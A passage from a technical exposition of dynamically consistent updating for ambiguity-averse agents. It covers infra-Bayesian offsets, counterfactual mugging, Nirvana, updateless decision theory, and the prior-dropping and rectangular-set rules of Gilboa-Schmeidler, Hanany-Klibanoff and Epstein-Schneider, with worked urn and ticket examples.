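CVaR(X) = max over thresholds s of ( s − E[max(s − X, 0)] / τ ).

The expectation is under the original distribution, and the best s separates the worst cases from the rest. If the agent plans to gamble, s = 8 gives a value of 8 − 1.5/0.5 = 5. Once s is fixed, the agent only needs to minimise its expected shortfall below s, which is a sum of one term per branch. It can therefore use dynamic programming, solving the last decisions first and working backwards, with one added state variable, the threshold s minus any rewards received so far. After heads, the gamble has an expected shortfall of 3 and the sure payoff has a shortfall of 4, so the agent gambles as planned.

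Like the offsets, the threshold makes the choice after heads depend on what tails would have paid. If tails had paid 3, the sure payoff would have been the better plan. A threshold of 3 would lead the agent to choose it, because only the gamble could fall below the threshold. One number is enough because sets of this kind have a regular shape. With 20 equally likely outcomes and τ = 1/2, the set has 184,756 extreme points, and an agent using offsets would have to store a scale and an offset for each.

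The threshold has to come from the right plan, though. When tails pays 10, taking the sure 4 is the wrong plan, but an agent that starts with a threshold of 4, one of the best for that plan, will still carry it out. At that threshold, the sure payoff has no shortfall and the gamble has a shortfall of 1. An offset computed from the wrong plan can mislead the agent in the same way.

### A worse plan that offsets also preserve

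Consider again the ticket that pays 1 if a fair coin lands heads, whose owner will hear whether the coin matches an event of unknown probability a. This time a buyer will pay 0.8 for the ticket after either answer. The four plans have these worst-case values:

| | Sell after "no match" | Keep after "no match" |
|---|---|---|
| Sell after "match" | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Keep after "match" | 0.4 | 0.5 |

Each answer has probability 1/2 under every prior, so a sale after one answer contributes 0.4. If the agent sells only after "match", the ticket it keeps after "no match" adds (1 − a)/2, which is zero when a = 1. If it sells only after "no match", the ticket it keeps adds a/2, which is zero when a = 0.

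Suppose the agent hears "match" and takes "keep" as its plan for the other answer. With the same offset as before, keeping the ticket is worth 0.5 under every prior, while selling has a worst case of 0.4, so the agent keeps it. It reasons the same way after "no match", so its plan is worth 0.5 instead of 0.8. If it had taken "sell" as its plan for the other answer, its offset would have been 0.4 under every prior. Selling would then have been worth 0.8 and keeping 0.4, so it would have sold.

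Raising the price doesn't help, because selling at a price of r after only one answer guarantees r/2, which is less than 1/2 for every r below 1. An agent that takes its plan to be keeping the ticket after the other answer will therefore refuse 0.99 for a ticket that was worth 1/2 under every prior before it heard the answer.

Dynamic consistency doesn't rule this out, because the agent's initial values also favour keeping the ticket after one answer if it is going to keep it after the other. The proof for offsets compares only plans that agree on the excluded branches, but selling after both answers and keeping after both differ on each branch. An expected-value maximiser can't get stuck like this, because its value is a sum with one term per branch and it can maximise each term separately. For the robust agent, the two decisions to keep the ticket hedge each other, and selling after only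 one answer removes the hedge.

Randomising doesn't help either if the agent revises its plan one branch at a time. If it starts from "keep" after both answers, selling with probability p after only one of them lowers the plan's value from 0.5 to 0.5 − 0.1p, whereas selling with probability p after both raises it to 0.5 + 0.3p. The agent must therefore optimise its plan as a whole and take its offsets from the optimised plan.

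### When the excluded branch depends on the choice

In counterfactual mugging, unlike in the ticket example, the agent's choice after one outcome affects what it receives after the other. A perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $100. If it lands tails, the predictor gives the agent $10,000 only if the agent would have paid on heads. A policy of paying is worth 0.5 × (−100) + 0.5 × 10,000 = $4,950, and a policy of refusing is worth nothing.

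Once the coin has landed heads, an agent that conditions on this fact compares −100 with 0 and refuses to pay. *Updateless Decision Theory*, a reference article on the online forum LessWrong, points out that the two most common decision theories, causal and evidential, are therefore dynamically inconsistent. A causal agent judges an act by its effects, and an evidential agent judges it by what it would be evidence for. An evidential agent will typically promise to pay if asked before it sees the coin. A causal agent will promise only if asked before the predictor has examined it, because after that its promise cannot affect the prediction.

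These agents can have a single prior and update it by Bayes' rule. In the earlier proof, conditioning preserved plans because two plans that differed only on one branch had the same payoff on all the others. Here the payoff on tails depends on what the agent does on heads, so the terms for the excluded branch no longer cancel.

Offsets solve the problem if the agent calculates a separate one for each act. After heads, paying contributes 0.5 × (−100) = −50 and has an offset of 0.5 × 10,000 = 5,000, for a total of 4,950. Refusing contributes nothing and has an offset of zero, so the agent pays. If the agent added 5,000 to both acts, refusing would total 5,000 and the agent would refuse.

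The predictor can be an ordinary person. In an example from LessWrong, Alice threatens to hunt Bob down if he steals from her. Once he has stolen, carrying out the threat only adds to her loss. But if Bob rarely steals from people who carry out their threats, Alice's policy affects how likely he is to rob her.

Derek Parfit's hitchhiker problem has a similar structure. A driver finds the agent stranded in a desert and takes it to the city only if he predicts it will pay him when they arrive. In Appel's version, the driver predicts correctly 99% of the time. The agent's utility is 0 if it dies, 0.4 if it survives and pays, and 0.5 if it survives without paying.

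| Policy | Probability of reaching the city | Utility there | Offset | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | 0.99 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.396 |
| Refuse | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.005 |

The offsets are zero because the agent dies in the excluded branch. The difference comes from the scale, since an agent that would refuse to pay is very unlikely to be in the city. If the agent rescaled the probabilities in each row to sum to 1, it would compare 0.4 with 0.5 and refuse to pay.

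### Belief functions

One set of a-measures cannot describe these problems, because the probabilities of the outcomes depend on the agent's policy. Kosoy and Appel use a belief function, which assigns a set of a-measures to every policy. Write Θ(π) for the set assigned to policy π, and U for the payoff function over histories. The worst-case value of the policy is

V(π) = min over (m, b) in Θ(π) of ( m(U) + b ).

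Suppose the agent has observed a history h, and its policy on all other branches is ρ. To compare continuations, it takes the set that Θ assigns to the combined policy "ρ elsewhere, σ after h" for each continuation σ. It then updates every a-measure in that set on h, as before, so each continuation has its own scales and offsets.

Kosoy and Appel prove that the agent prefers σ to σ′ after h exactly when, at the start, it would have preferred "ρ elsewhere, σ after h" to "ρ elsewhere, σ′ after h". As with a single set, this holds because the value of σ after the update, before any rescaling, equals V of the combined policy. If the agent rescales, it must subtract the same number from the value of every continuation and use the same divisor for all of them. In counterfactual mugging, if it subtracted each act's own offset, it would value paying at −50 and refusing at 0, so it would refuse.

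The theorem holds ρ fixed, so the agent can still get stuck with the ticket. Kosoy and Appel also require that changes to the policy in the distant future have little effect on the present. This allows a predictor who rewards the agent now for what it will do over the next 100 rounds, but not one who rewards it only if it will do the same thing forever. They use this condition to prove that a best policy exists.

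### Nirvana

A belief function needs an entry for every policy, which makes it hard to use in a practical algorithm. Kosoy and Appel can often replace it with a set of ordinary environments, which depend on the agent's actions but not on its policy. Each environment contains a fixed prediction of the policy. If the agent ever acts against the prediction, it enters an imaginary state called Nirvana and receives a very high or infinite reward N. This reward is too high for an environment with a false prediction to be the worst case, so the worst case is the environment with the correct prediction.

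| Counterfactual mugging | Environment that predicts "pay" | Environment that predicts "refuse" |
|---|---|---|
| Agent pays | 4,950 | 0.5N |
| Agent refuses | 5,000 + 0.5N | 0 |

If N is at least 9,900, the worst case is 4,950 for paying and 0 for refusing, which are the correct values of the two policies.

Appel originally saw this way of ruling out impossible cases as something of a hack, but later found that it follows from the most obvious way of translating a hypothesis about the whole world into one about what the agent will experience. The infinite version also requires an agent that does not randomise. A randomising agent would have some chance of contradicting any fixed prediction, so its expected reward would be infinite in every environment.

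The device works badly when a false prediction keeps the agent out of the situation where it could prove the prediction wrong. In Parfit's hitchhiker, the worst case for paying is the smaller of 0.396 and 0.01N, because an agent that the driver expects to refuse has only a 1% chance of reaching the city and paying. The worst case for refusing is the smaller of 0.005 and 0.99N. N = 100 gives the correct values, 0.396 and 0.005, but N = 1 gives 0.01 and 0.005. The agent still pays, but Appel notes that the two values are suspiciously close, and that in similar problems the agent would choose wrongly. If the driver is a perfect predictor, an agent that the driver expects to refuse always dies in the desert, so both policies have a worst case of 0 even with an infinite N.

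*Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism* describes a case where this could cost the agent almost a million dollars. The agent sees two transparent boxes and can take one or both. One contains $1,000. A perfect predictor puts $1 million in the other if it predicts that the agent would take only that box on seeing it full. The article's version of Nirvana gives a contradicted prediction the best possible payoff instead of an infinite one. Whatever the agent's policy, its worst case is an environment where the prediction is that it would take both boxes, so the second is left empty. The agent then never sees a full box and cannot contradict the prediction. It therefore plans to take both boxes if the second is empty, for $1,000, and is indifferent about what to do if the second is full. It may choose to take both in that case too, although taking only the full box would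 have earned it $1 million.

The device works again if the predictor sometimes makes mistakes and the agent plays many rounds. Suppose the second box is full in 1% of rounds even when the predictor expects the agent to take both. The agent is still indifferent in a single round. Over 100 rounds, however, a policy of taking only the full box has a worst-case value of about 63% of the maximum, because the agent will probably contradict a false prediction at some point, while always taking both is worth about 1%. Over 1,000 rounds, the value of taking only the full box rises to about 96%.

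The article excludes the bad cases with a condition it calls pseudocausality. The condition fails if a suboptimal policy differs from the best one only in situations that never arise under the suboptimal policy. It fails for the hitchhiker whose driver predicts perfectly, because a hitchhiker who would refuse to pay never reaches the city. It holds in counterfactual mugging, because the predictor asks a refuser for money half the time. The article proves that under this condition, policies that are optimal in the translated problem become optimal in the original one as the agent discounts the future less and less.

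### Updateless decision theory

An agent can also avoid offsets by never updating. Under updateless decision theory, proposed by Wei Dai, it chooses the policy with the highest expected utility under its prior, then does what that policy prescribes for whatever it observes. It pays in counterfactual mugging because the policy of paying is worth $4,950, and it does not reconsider after seeing heads. LessWrong connects this to AI safety because an AI system whose preferences conflict over time has a reason to modify itself, which is risky.

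An agent following the first version of Dai's theory could get stuck in much the same way as the owner of the ticket, because it chose each action separately by its expected utility under the prior. In an example on LessWrong, an agent sees a coin toss and then asks for $10 or $20. It gets nothing if a simulation shows that it would have asked for a different amount had the coin landed the other way. If the agent expects to ask for $10 in the other case, it does best to ask for $10 in this one. An agent following Dai's revised version optimises the whole policy and always asks for $20. The rules of this game make the payoff depend on both choices, whereas with the ticket each payoff depends on one choice, and the two choices are linked only because a single prior has to be worst for the whole plan.

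Kosoy and Appel prove that their agent makes the same choices as an updateless one. In a single environment that depends on the agent's policy, their agent ranks highest the policies with the highest expected utility, as in Dai's theory. For a set of such environments, it ranks highest the policies with the highest worst-case expected payoff over the set, as long as distant changes in policy have little effect on the present. The result applies when the agent chooses a whole policy at the start. An agent that later updates with offsets will follow such a policy if it uses the rest of that policy as its plan for the excluded branches.

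The updateless agent has to keep its original prior and look up its response to the complete history each time it acts. The agent with offsets can forget the details of an excluded branch once it has added up the branch's value, but it must first settle its utility function and what it would have done in that branch.

Both agents also have to reason about their own behaviour before they have decided how to behave. According to LessWrong, an updateless agent needs to know what it would do in every possible world, although this is what it is trying to work out, and nobody has fully formalised this kind of logical uncertainty. *Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism* lists as an advantage of the infra-Bayesian approach that it can run as code in an agent that learns from its environment. Aryal and colleagues tested their program on Newcomb's problem, in which an opaque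 box holds $1 million only if a predictor expects the agent to leave behind a second box containing $1,000. Their agent found the best strategy, taking only the opaque box. The program handles only problems with finitely many outcomes and no changing state, so it avoids most of the work of evaluating a plan over a large tree.

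## Updating only the priors that support the plan

An agent with offsets keeps every prior and attaches a number to each. It could instead drop the priors that would make it abandon its plan and continue as an ordinary robust agent with those that remain. Both methods are easiest to understand through a family of rules in *Updating Ambiguous Beliefs* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1991; final version 1993).

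### Filling in the excluded branches

Suppose the agent has observed E and must choose between f and f′, which specify payoffs only on E. Its original preferences rank complete plans, so they cannot compare f and f′ directly. Gilboa and Schmeidler complete both options with the same payoffs g outside E. The agent prefers f to f′ after E exactly when, at the start, it would have preferred "f on E, g elsewhere" to "f′ on E, g elsewhere". The choice of g can change a robust agent's ranking, although it makes no difference to an expected-value maximiser.

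Gilboa and Schmeidler favour setting g to the best possible outcome, a choice they call pessimistic. As Pires (2002) explains in *A Rule for Updating Ambiguous Beliefs*, the agent acts as if it would have won the best prize had E not occurred, so its later preferences reflect disappointment that E did occur. Gilboa and Schmeidler think this attitude suits an agent that dislikes uncertainty.

This choice leads to maximum-likelihood updating, which conditions only the priors that gave E the highest probability. Let M be the best payoff. Under a prior q, the completed option is worth

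q(E) × E_q[f | E] + (1 − q(E)) × M = M − q(E) × (M − E_q[f | E]).

A prior can lower this value by making f do badly on E, or by making E more probable, so that the agent is more likely to miss M. If M is far above any payoff of f, the second effect dominates. The worst prior is then whichever of the priors giving E the highest probability makes f do worst.

In the urn, the best payoff is 1, so the agent uses 1 as the payoff on yellow in both versions of the problem. Every option then does worst under α = 5/12, the prior that makes "not yellow" most probable. Red is therefore worth 5/9 and black 4/9, as before.

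Gilboa and Schmeidler proved the link with maximum likelihood only for a limited class of robust agents. Roughly, these are agents whose prior set contains every distribution that respects the set's lowest probability for each event. The urn's set qualifies. *Relative Maximum Likelihood Updating of Ambiguous Beliefs* (Cheng, 2019) gives an example of a set that does not. It consists of the weighted averages of three distributions over three outcomes: one is even, one splits its probability equally between the first and third outcomes, and one splits it equally between the second and third. The agent learns that the third outcome did not occur, and considers a bet that pays 1 on the first outcome and 0 on the second. Only the even distribution gave this news its highest probability, 2/3, so maximum-likelihood updating values the bet at 1/2. Suppose instead that the agent compares payoffs by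 their worst-case values before the news, filling in the best payoff, 1, on the third outcome. The bet then has a worst-case value of 1/2, while a sure payoff of 1/2, filled in the same way, has a worst-case value of 2/3. The agent therefore values the bet at less than 1/2, and the exact value is 1/4.

The two rules agree on this bet again if the filled-in payoff is at least 2. If the bet paid 2 instead of 1, the threshold would be 4. Cheng therefore gives each option its own threshold and fills in a payoff at least that high. This is the first characterisation of maximum-likelihood updating for robust agents in general. It also makes the pessimistic story less natural, because the agent may have to imagine that it missed a prize much better than anything at stake.

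Prior-by-prior updating, by contrast, in effect assigns the excluded branches the value that the option under consideration has after the observation. Pires proves that this property characterises the rule when every prior gave the observation a positive probability. Pires considers the rule appropriate for a cautious agent, which would reject a prior only if it was sure the prior was false.

The agent can also set g to what its actual plan would have yielded. It then ranks its options exactly as an agent with offsets would, because the offset update gives f the worst-case value of "f on E, g elsewhere". Kosoy has acknowledged that the correct update rule already appeared in Gilboa and Schmeidler's paper, as an ordering of actions without a-measures. Gilboa and Schmeidler's own rules fix g in advance, however, whereas an agent that uses its actual plan needs a new g for each problem. Kosoy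 considers the main novelty of infra-Bayesianism to be its combination of sets of probabilities with reinforcement learning theory.

Hanany and Klibanoff attribute the rule based on the actual plan to Machina and Schmeidler, who used it in 1992. They also report a 1993 theorem by Epstein and Le Breton that seems to rule it out for an agent with Ellsberg's preferences. Epstein and Le Breton assumed that the agent follows the rule and, both before and after the observation, satisfies all of Savage's axioms except the one that makes excluded branches irrelevant. They proved that such an agent must base its choices on a single probability distribution.

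This result does not apply to an agent with offsets, because its later preferences violate another of Savage's axioms. That axiom requires a person to prefer betting on the same colour whatever the size of the prize. Suppose yellow pays 1 and a correct bet on black or red pays s, where s > 1. With offsets, red is worth 5/12 + s/4 and black is worth 1/4 + s/3, so the agent bets on red if s < 2 and on black if s > 2. This switch is reasonable because a payment of 1 on yellow fully hedges a bet of 1 on red but only part of a bet of 3. No set of distributions over black and red can produce this switch, because changing the prize would multiply the worst-case values of both bets by the same factor.

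### Finding a prior that supports the plan

Hanany and Klibanoff require the agent to remain an ordinary robust agent after the observation, with a set of probability distributions over the branch it has reached and no offsets. Each distribution must be the Bayesian update of one of the original priors. The agent therefore cannot add new priors and only has to decide which of the original ones to keep.

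A prior supports the plan if, under that prior, the planned option has at least as high an expected value as every feasible option with the same payoffs on the excluded branches. An agent that kept only one supporting prior and conditioned it by Bayes' rule would carry out its plan, for the same reason any expected-value maximiser does.

The minimax theorem guarantees that such a prior exists if the agent can randomise among its plans. Under standard conditions on the plans, the theorem implies that

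max over plans π of ( min over q in C of E_q[π] ) = min over q in C of ( max over plans π of E_q[π] ).

Let v be the common value, π\* a plan that attains the maximum on the left, and q\* a prior that attains the minimum on the right. The plan π\* is worth at least v under every prior, including q\*. No plan is worth more than v under q\*, by the choice of q\*. So π\* is worth exactly v under q\* and is a best plan under that prior. In the game that Grünwald and Halpern describe, q\* is an equilibrium choice for the bookie who moves before the observation.

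When yellow pays 1, the better of the two bets is worth 1 − α if α is below 1/3, and 2/3 otherwise. The minimum is 2/3, so q\* can be any prior with α from 1/3 to 5/12. Each of these priors makes red at least as probable as black, which supports the plan to bet on red. When yellow pays nothing, the better bet is worth 1/3 if α is at most 1/3, and α otherwise. The minimum is 1/3, so q\* can be any prior with α from 1/4 to 1/3, which supports the plan to bet on black.

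Without randomisation, there may be no supporting prior. Suppose an agent knows nothing about the relative chances of black and red, and can either take a sure 0.4 or choose a colour and receive 1 if it comes up. If the agent cannot toss a coin, the sure payment has the best worst case. But no prior supports this choice, because under any prior one of the colours has a chance of at least 1/2, so betting on it has a higher expected payoff than 0.4. If the agent can toss a coin to choose the colour, it will, because its expected payoff is then 1/2 whatever the chances are, and even odds support that plan. The offset rule also works for agents that cannot randomise.

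### How many priors the agent can keep

A robust agent that kept only one prior would become an ordinary Bayesian after its first observation. To keep more, Hanany and Klibanoff start with a supporting prior r and add any prior under which the planned option does at least as well after the observation as it does under r. The planned option's worst case over this larger set is then its value under r. Any other option's worst case is at most that option's value under r, which is at most the planned option's value under r, so the planned option is still best.

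Hanany and Klibanoff prove that every dynamically consistent rule that meets their restrictions has this form. Choosing r to be the supporting prior under which the planned option does worst gives the largest set, so the agent drops only the priors it must to keep its plan. They call this rule ambiguity-maximising and prove that it exists whenever every prior gives the observation a positive probability.

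In the urn, the rule keeps these probabilities of black after "not yellow":

| Options after "not yellow" | When yellow pays 0 | When yellow pays 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Black or red | 1/2 to 4/7 | 4/9 to 1/2 |
| Black, red or a sure 19/36 | 19/36 to 4/7 | 4/9 to 17/36 |

Prior-by-prior updating would keep the whole range from 4/9 to 4/7 in every case. With two options, the sets for the two versions of the problem have only even odds in common. Adding the sure payment rules out even odds too, so no single updated set works for both problems.

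The set can depend on the available options even when the plan does not change. Suppose yellow pays 1, and the agent will have 3 to spend on tickets if the ball is not yellow. A ticket on black or red costs 1 and pays 1 if its colour comes up, and the agent can buy fractions of a ticket. Its best plan is to buy two tickets on black and one on red. The red ticket balances the payment on yellow, so the plan is worth 4/3 under every prior.

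After the announcement, the agent will be content with this mixture only if it judges black and red tickets equally good value. It holds more tickets on black, so its worst case is the lowest probability of black in its updated set, which must therefore be exactly 1/2. If a ticket on black costs 5, a ticket on red costs 4 and the agent has 14 to spend, two on black and one on red is still the best plan, but the lowest probability of black must now be 5/9 to match the prices. Hanany and Klibanoff use a similar pair of menus to prove that no update rule of their kind can ignore which plans were available.

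The dependence has limits. The agent can ignore any option that pays differently from the plan on the excluded branches. Among the remaining options, it can also ignore any that another dominates on the branch it has reached. It can also use a rule that doesn't depend on which of several equally good plans it chose, but it may then have to discard more priors. In one of Hanany and Klibanoff's examples, the updated probability of the first outcome can range from 0.125 to 0.6 under one optimal plan and from 0.6 to 7/9 under another, so a rule that treats both plans alike can keep only 0.6.

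Finding the supporting priors is straightforward in a small problem. If f\* is the planned option, each rival f removes the priors for which

sum over outcomes x in E of q(x) × ( f\*(x) − f(x) )

is negative. This is a linear condition on q, so a standard linear-programming routine can handle it. Hanany, Klibanoff and Marom (2011), in *Dynamically Consistent Updating of Multiple Prior Beliefs*, developed algorithms for dynamically consistent updating that depend on the available payoffs, an optimal plan, or both. They describe the algorithms as concise and easy to implement.

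### Dropping priors compared with adding offsets

Payoffs from the excluded branches drop out of the condition on supporting priors, because every eligible rival has the same payoffs there as the plan. If a yellow ball would have won a bottle of wine, an agent with offsets must know how much it values the wine before it can choose between black and red. An agent that drops priors only has to remember that it planned to bet on red and what else it could have chosen. This agent needed to value the wine only when it made the plan.

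Both methods keep the planned option at the top of the ranking. Offsets also preserve the order of all the other options, provided the agent compares them with the same payoffs on the excluded branches. Hanany and Klibanoff prove that no rule of their kind can preserve that order in every problem. Such a rule also can't always keep a strictly better plan strictly better. When all the tickets cost 1, for example, the plan to buy two on black and one on red is initially worth 4/3, and spending everything on black is worth 5/4. After the announcement, both are worth 3/2 at even odds. The agent is then willing to carry out its plan, but it needs a separate rule that breaks ties in the plan's favour. Otherwise it may switch to black only, which was initially worth 1/12 less.

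The ranking of options that the agent did not plan to take can reverse. Suppose tickets on black cost 4, tickets on red cost 3, the agent has 29 to spend, and yellow still pays 1. One of several equally good plans is to buy five tickets on black and three on red. Because the agent buys both colours, only odds of 4 to 3 in favour of black, matching the prices, support this plan. Even the ambiguity-maximising rule then keeps just one distribution, with a probability of 4/7 for black.

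| Tickets on black and red | Value with offsets | Value after dropping priors |
|---|---|---|
| 5 and 3 (the plan) | 2.83 | 4.14 |
| 4 and 3 | 2.50 | 3.57 |
| 6.5 and 0 | 2.42 | 3.71 |

The two columns are on different scales, so only the order within each column matters. If the seller unexpectedly withdraws the planned purchase, leaving only the other two options, an agent with offsets takes four and three, in line with its initial preferences. An agent that has dropped priors takes six and a half tickets on black.

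The two methods agree on the whole ranking if a single prior is worst for every option once the agent counts the payoffs on the excluded branches. The offset is then the same for every option, and an agent that keeps only that prior doesn't need it. In the urn where yellow pays 1, the prior with α = 5/12 is worst for every option that pays between 0 and 1 on black and red. An agent that keeps only this prior values red at 5/9, a coin toss at 1/2 and black at 4/9, which preserves its original order. The ambiguity-maximising rule keeps more priors but matches the original preferences less well. It values both red and the coin toss at 1/2, although the coin toss was initially worth 1/24 less than the bet on red.

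The surviving priors are also hard to interpret as the agent's new beliefs. In the earlier example, the agent owns a ticket that pays 1 if a fair coin lands heads, and will hear whether the coin matches an event A of unknown probability a. If a buyer will pay 0.4 for the ticket after either answer, the best plan is to keep it. After "match", the chance of heads is a, so the ambiguity-maximising rule keeps only the priors with a of at least 0.4. After "no match", the chance of heads is 1 − a, so the rule keeps only those with a of at most 0.6. But every prior gave each answer a probability of 1/2, and neither answer is evidence about A. The agent drops different priors in the two cases only because it wants to keep the ticket in both. Hanany and Klibanoff note that one may view dynamic consistency psychologically as a form of rationalisation, in which updated preferences support earlier choices.

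Dropping priors could cause trouble when the agent faces a decision it did not plan for. Suppose each α describes a possible composition of the urn. An agent that planned to bet on red drops every α below 1/3 when it hears "not yellow". If someone then puts the ball back and offers bets on a long series of further draws, the agent has no prior left that fits an urn with 30 red balls out of 120, whereas an agent using offsets would still have one.

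## Enlarging the prior set until backward reasoning works

Dropping priors preserves a plan by making the agent less pessimistic after an observation. The agent can instead be more pessimistic from the start, by adding priors until its initial ranking of plans agrees with its later rankings under prior-by-prior updating. Backward induction then finds a plan that the agent ranks best and carries out.

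### Rectangular sets

Suppose the agent will observe exactly one of the events E₁, …, Eₙ, and each of its priors gives all of them positive probability. Bastianello, Faro and Santos (2020), in *Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality*, define the rectangular hull of the prior set C as

R(C) = { q₀(E₁) × q₁(· | E₁) + … + q₀(Eₙ) × qₙ(· | Eₙ) : q₀, q₁, …, qₙ in C }.

Each distribution in the hull combines one prior's probabilities for the observations with conditional distributions that can come from a different prior in C for each observation. Using the same prior throughout gives that prior back, so the hull contains C. The set C is rectangular if it equals its hull. Similarly, in an ordinary rectangle, any permitted horizontal coordinate can go with any permitted vertical one.

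Over the hull, the minimum splits branch by branch:

min over q in R(C) of E_q[f] = min over q₀ in C of ( sum over i of q₀(Eᵢ) × vᵢ ), where vᵢ = min over q in C of E_q[f | Eᵢ].

The worst conditional distribution on one branch no longer restricts which distribution can be chosen on another, so each branch contributes its own minimum, vᵢ, to the initial value of f. An agent that updates prior by prior will also assign f the value vᵢ after observing Eᵢ. Improving f on one branch raises that branch's vᵢ without changing the other terms, so it also raises the initial value, and a plan that is best on every branch is therefore best at the start.

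Epstein and Schneider (2003), in *Recursive multiple-priors*, proved that dynamic consistency requires a rectangular prior set. Their agent faces a fixed sequence of observations. After every possible history, its preferences satisfy the maxmin axioms and it ignores excluded branches. Their version of dynamic consistency runs from later preferences to earlier ones. If one plan will be at least as good as another tomorrow whatever the agent observes, it must be at least as good today, and if it will also be strictly better after some possible observation, it must be strictly better today. Such an agent never abandons its best plan for a continuation it prefers, because the plan with that continuation would have ranked higher from the start. Given some routine conditions, the agent meets all these requirements exactly when its prior set is rectangular and it updates prior by prior.

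The set has to be rectangular for the agent to be dynamically consistent. Suppose we replace the payoffs of any plan f after each observation Eᵢ with the sure amount vᵢ. The agent will be indifferent between the two plans whatever it observes, so dynamic consistency requires it to be indifferent at the start. The initial value of the sure amounts is the right-hand side of the equation above, which is the worst-case value of f over the hull. So C and its hull give every plan the same worst-case value. Two closed, convex sets that do this are identical, so C equals its hull.

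The theorem concerns the agent's whole ranking of plans, so it is compatible with Grünwald and Halpern's example of an unrelated coin toss, where conditioning gives an optimal plan although the set is not rectangular. Before the toss, guessing 0 after heads and 1 after tails has an expected payoff of 1/2, which is better than a sure 0.4. After either result, the guess has a worst-case payoff of 0, so the sure 0.4 is better. The ranking of these two plans reverses, although neither is better than tossing a second coin to choose the guess.

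With many observations in sequence, the agent applies the same split at every step. Let u be its payoff in the current period and β its discount factor. The value V of a plan then satisfies

V now = u + β × min over distributions for the next observation of E[V next period].

This is a robust version of the Bellman equation, the basis of dynamic programming. To use it, the agent only needs a set of probabilities for the next observation after each history. Epstein and Schneider point out that the agent can choose these one-step sets freely and each choice determines exactly one rectangular set.

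One of their examples is a quantity that rises or falls by 1 each period, where the chance of a rise is between (1 − k)/2 and (1 + k)/2. If k = 0.2, the range is 0.4 to 0.6. Consider a bet that pays 1 if the first two moves are in the same direction. In the rectangular set, the chance of a rise can depend on the previous move. It can be 0.4 after a rise and 0.6 after a fall, so the bet is worth 0.4. If the agent knew that the chance of a rise, p, was the same in both periods, the chance of winning would be p² + (1 − p)², which is never below 0.5.

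### The price in the urn

In Hanany and Klibanoff's urn, the probability of "not yellow" ranges from 7/12 to 3/4, and the probability of black given "not yellow" ranges from 4/9 to 4/7. The original priors pair the lowest probability of "not yellow" with the highest conditional probability of black, and the highest with the lowest, so black always has probability 1/3. The hull allows every pairing, so the probability of black can be anything from 7/12 × 4/9 = 7/27 to 3/4 × 4/7 = 3/7.

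| Bet | Worst case over the original set | Worst case over the hull |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 1/3 | 7/27 |
| Red | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Black or yellow | 7/12 | 7/12 |
| Red or yellow | 2/3 | 4/7 |

Only the bets with known odds lose value. "Red or yellow" falls below "black or yellow" by 1/84, so the agent now plans to bet on black when yellow pays 1. It still wants to bet on black after hearing "not yellow", so it does not reverse its plan, and a trader cannot charge it for exchanging "black or yellow" for "red or yellow" and back again.

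But the agent has given up half of Ellsberg's pattern. It still prefers black to red, though it no longer prefers "red or yellow" to "black or yellow". Enlarging the set has changed the agent's initial opinion of its later choice, but it still bets on black, as the naive agent did, so by the standard of the original set it still loses 1/12 (or 1/24 if it can toss a coin).

Epstein and Schneider found the same reversal in their own version of the urn. They concluded that ambiguity makes dynamic consistency problematic in some settings, and recommended their model for others, such as those common in macroeconomics and finance. In their view, the difficulty arises only when people have strong intuitions about bets that the next observation will not settle. The bet on "red or yellow" is such a bet, because an agent that hears "not yellow" still doesn't know whether it has won.

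Enlarging the prior set has a greater drawback when the original set is wider. Bastianello and colleagues use an urn in which one colour has a known probability of 1/3 and the other two can share the rest in any proportion. If black is the known colour and the announcement concerns yellow, the probability of black ranges from 1/9 to 1 in the hull. A bet on black is then worth 1/9 and a bet on "red or yellow" is worth 0. The agent prefers the first bet, although it was told that the first wins a third of the time and the second two thirds of the time. Bastianello and colleagues accept this preference as a reflection of the ambiguity that the announcement will bring. They also quote Ghirardato, Maccheroni and Marinacci, who would rather allow some reversals and consider dynamic consistency compelling only for comparisons that ambiguity does not affect.

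Dilation produces an equally extreme case with the earlier ticket on a fair coin, whose owner will hear whether the coin matches an event of unknown probability. Under every original prior, the chances of heads after the two answers average 1/2. The hull can combine chances from different priors, so both can be 0. The probability of heads can then be anything from 0 to 1, and the ticket is worth nothing even before the owner hears the answer, so the owner would sell it for 0.01 immediately rather than wait.

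### Deriving the hull from what the agent knows

Some of these distributions contradict what the agent was told about the urn. Epstein and Schneider distinguish the probability laws that an agent considers possible from the set that represents its preferences. Only the second incorporates the agent's reasoning, including backward induction. On this reading, the agent still believes that a third of the balls are black, and the number 3/7 comes from how the agent will evaluate bets after the announcement.

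Bastianello and colleagues derive the rectangular hull by imagining a government that consults experts. The government adopts one policy over another if all its experts prefer it, and otherwise judges each policy by the expert most pessimistic about it. It may then want to reverse its decisions once news arrives, so it adds experts without removing any. The enlarged group must have the same range of opinions as the original about how likely each piece of news is and about what will follow from it. The rectangular hull is the largest group that meets these conditions. It is also the smallest rectangular set that contains the original priors, so it is the only rectangular enlargement that keeps the same one-step judgements.

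Ceron and Vergopoulos (2020), in *Recursive objective and subjective multiple priors*, reach the same set from a compromise between objective information, dynamic consistency and ambiguity aversion. They require the agent to follow its objective information when it compares options whose outcomes the next observation will settle. The agent must be cautious about an option that would remain uncertain after that observation, and may strictly prefer it to a settled one only if the objective information favours the uncertain option after at least one possible observation.

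Their example is an urn with 100 balls, containing as many red as yellow and as many blue as pink. A bet on "blue or yellow" wins with probability 1/2 whatever the proportions. The agent will first hear whether the ball is one of red and blue or one of yellow and pink, and after either announcement its chance of winning could be anything from 0 to 1. A cautious agent therefore treats the bet as worthless from the start. Ceron and Vergopoulos defend this by arguing that the objective comparison does not reflect the ambiguity the agent will face on each branch. This reasonably describes an agent that must judge each branch separately, but it gives an agent that can keep to its plan no reason to reject an even bet. *Dynamically consistent preferences under imprecise probabilistic information* allows a less drastic enlargement. There, the agent's subjective set is rectangular and, under suitable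 axioms, lies within the hull of the objective information but need not fill it.

### A different announcement needs a different set

A set can be rectangular for one order of observations and not for another. If the announcement concerned black instead of yellow, the original set would already be rectangular, because black has probability 1/3 under every prior and so every conditional distribution is combined with the same probability of the announcement. The enlarged set would not be rectangular for this announcement. Some of its priors give black a probability of 3/7, and some give red as much as 5/8 of the remaining probability, but no prior in the set does both.

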